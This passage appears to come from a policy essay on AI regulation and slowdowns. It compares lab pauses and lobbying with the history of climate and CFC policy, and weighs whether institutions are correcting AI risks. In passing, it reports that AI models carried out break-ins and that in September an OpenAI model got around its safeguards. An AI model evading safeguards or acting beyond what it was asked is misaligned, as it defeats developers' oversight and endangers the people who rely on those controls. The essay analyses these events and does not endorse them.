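Other rules keep people involved in particular decisions. Since 2018, EU law has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional, not just an AI system, to decide whether a health insurer may refuse to cover treatment as medically unnecessary. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on AI alone to fire people. Legislators returned to the issue in 2026.

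Slow trends have led to some rules, even without a disaster. But a rule requiring a manager to approve each dismissal doesn't limit how many people a company dismisses.

### Voters, donors and deadlines

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. But hardly anyone named AI when Gallup asked that year about the country's most important problem. This wide but shallow support fits a harm that is spread thinly across many people, although the incidents of 2026 may have made people care more.

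AI companies and investors have much more at stake. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national set of AI rules instead of different state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. These contributions show that the AI industry is divided, as businesses were over the Waxman–Markey climate bill. The figures leave out most of the 2026 campaign, so they can't show which side spent more overall.

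Companies that call for a slowdown may gain from one. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics worry a slowdown could entrench the largest developers just as others are trying to catch up. DuPont likewise expected to sell substitutes for CFCs when it supported limits on them. A company's warning can be true even if the company has a commercial motive, but that motive is a good reason for somebody else to write the rules. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to the most advanced developers, which should protect smaller companies from its direct costs.

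The delay before harm arrives explains less of the inaction here than it does for climate change, because people hardly discount damage they expect within a year. If Amodei is right about the timing, the swarm he describes could arrive as early as March 2027, well before the next presidential election. But governments act slowly even when a danger is close. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

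Gradual disempowerment has no such deadline, and its early stages may make people richer. A politician who restricted AI to prevent it would impose costs now and might never be able to show voters the benefit.

### What companies and states do about rivals

Early in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's later delay shows that a company can slow down a little. This fits economists' model of free-riding, in which a party acting alone does something, but too little.

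Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He is therefore willing to accept a wait four to six times as long if his rivals must wait too. This is also what one would expect if free-riding holds the company back, although a company can ask for a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass.

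The lull in August looked more like an assurance game. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the leading developers to racing drivers under a caution flag, although they had made no formal agreement to slow down. But OpenAI and Anthropic were each dealing with break-ins of their own, so they may not have been responding to each other.

Rivalry between states limits what even supporters of a slowdown will accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Chan thinks Trump agreed to talks partly because he is confident the United States is ahead. If so, a narrower lead could make him less willing to continue.

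### Is correction working?

The hopeful view rests mainly on the speed of the response. OpenAI paused training within weeks of the break-ins, whereas governments took 13 years from the first warning to agree on limits for CFCs. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, which means far fewer people have to agree than in climate policy. Those companies also issue many of the warnings. Exxon's executives cast doubt on their own scientists' forecasts, but Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

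The comparison with CFCs makes the AI companies look better than they should, because a company can stop its own work much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. It also measures their response time from the break-ins instead of the first warnings. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, and a public letter called for a pause in 2023. He thinks a pause then would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He may be right about rogue agents, but waiting is riskier when the danger is a gradual loss of influence, because people may have less power to act once the evidence is clear.

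The companies have also kept building the technology while speaking openly about its danger. In January, Amodei (2026) doubted in *The Adolescence of Technology* whether society was mature enough to handle the power AI would bring. The next month, his company, Anthropic, withdrew its promise to pause. In November, it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, 11 days before he announced the delay. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that even its safety standards are far too low.

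The September incident also supports the less hopeful reading. OpenAI had already paused once and moved resources to safety before another of its models got around its safeguards. The company may have caught that model because it was watching more closely, so the incident doesn't prove that the first pause failed. But nobody outside the companies has yet shown that the pauses made the models safer. Amodei himself says voluntary measures aren't enough, and the federal law he wants doesn't exist.

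The record is fair evidence that AI companies will react when their systems visibly do something nobody asked for. It provides little evidence about whether they would hold back when AI does exactly what its owners want and fewer people are needed as a result. Employers can still replace staff with the current model during a six-week delay in training the next one.
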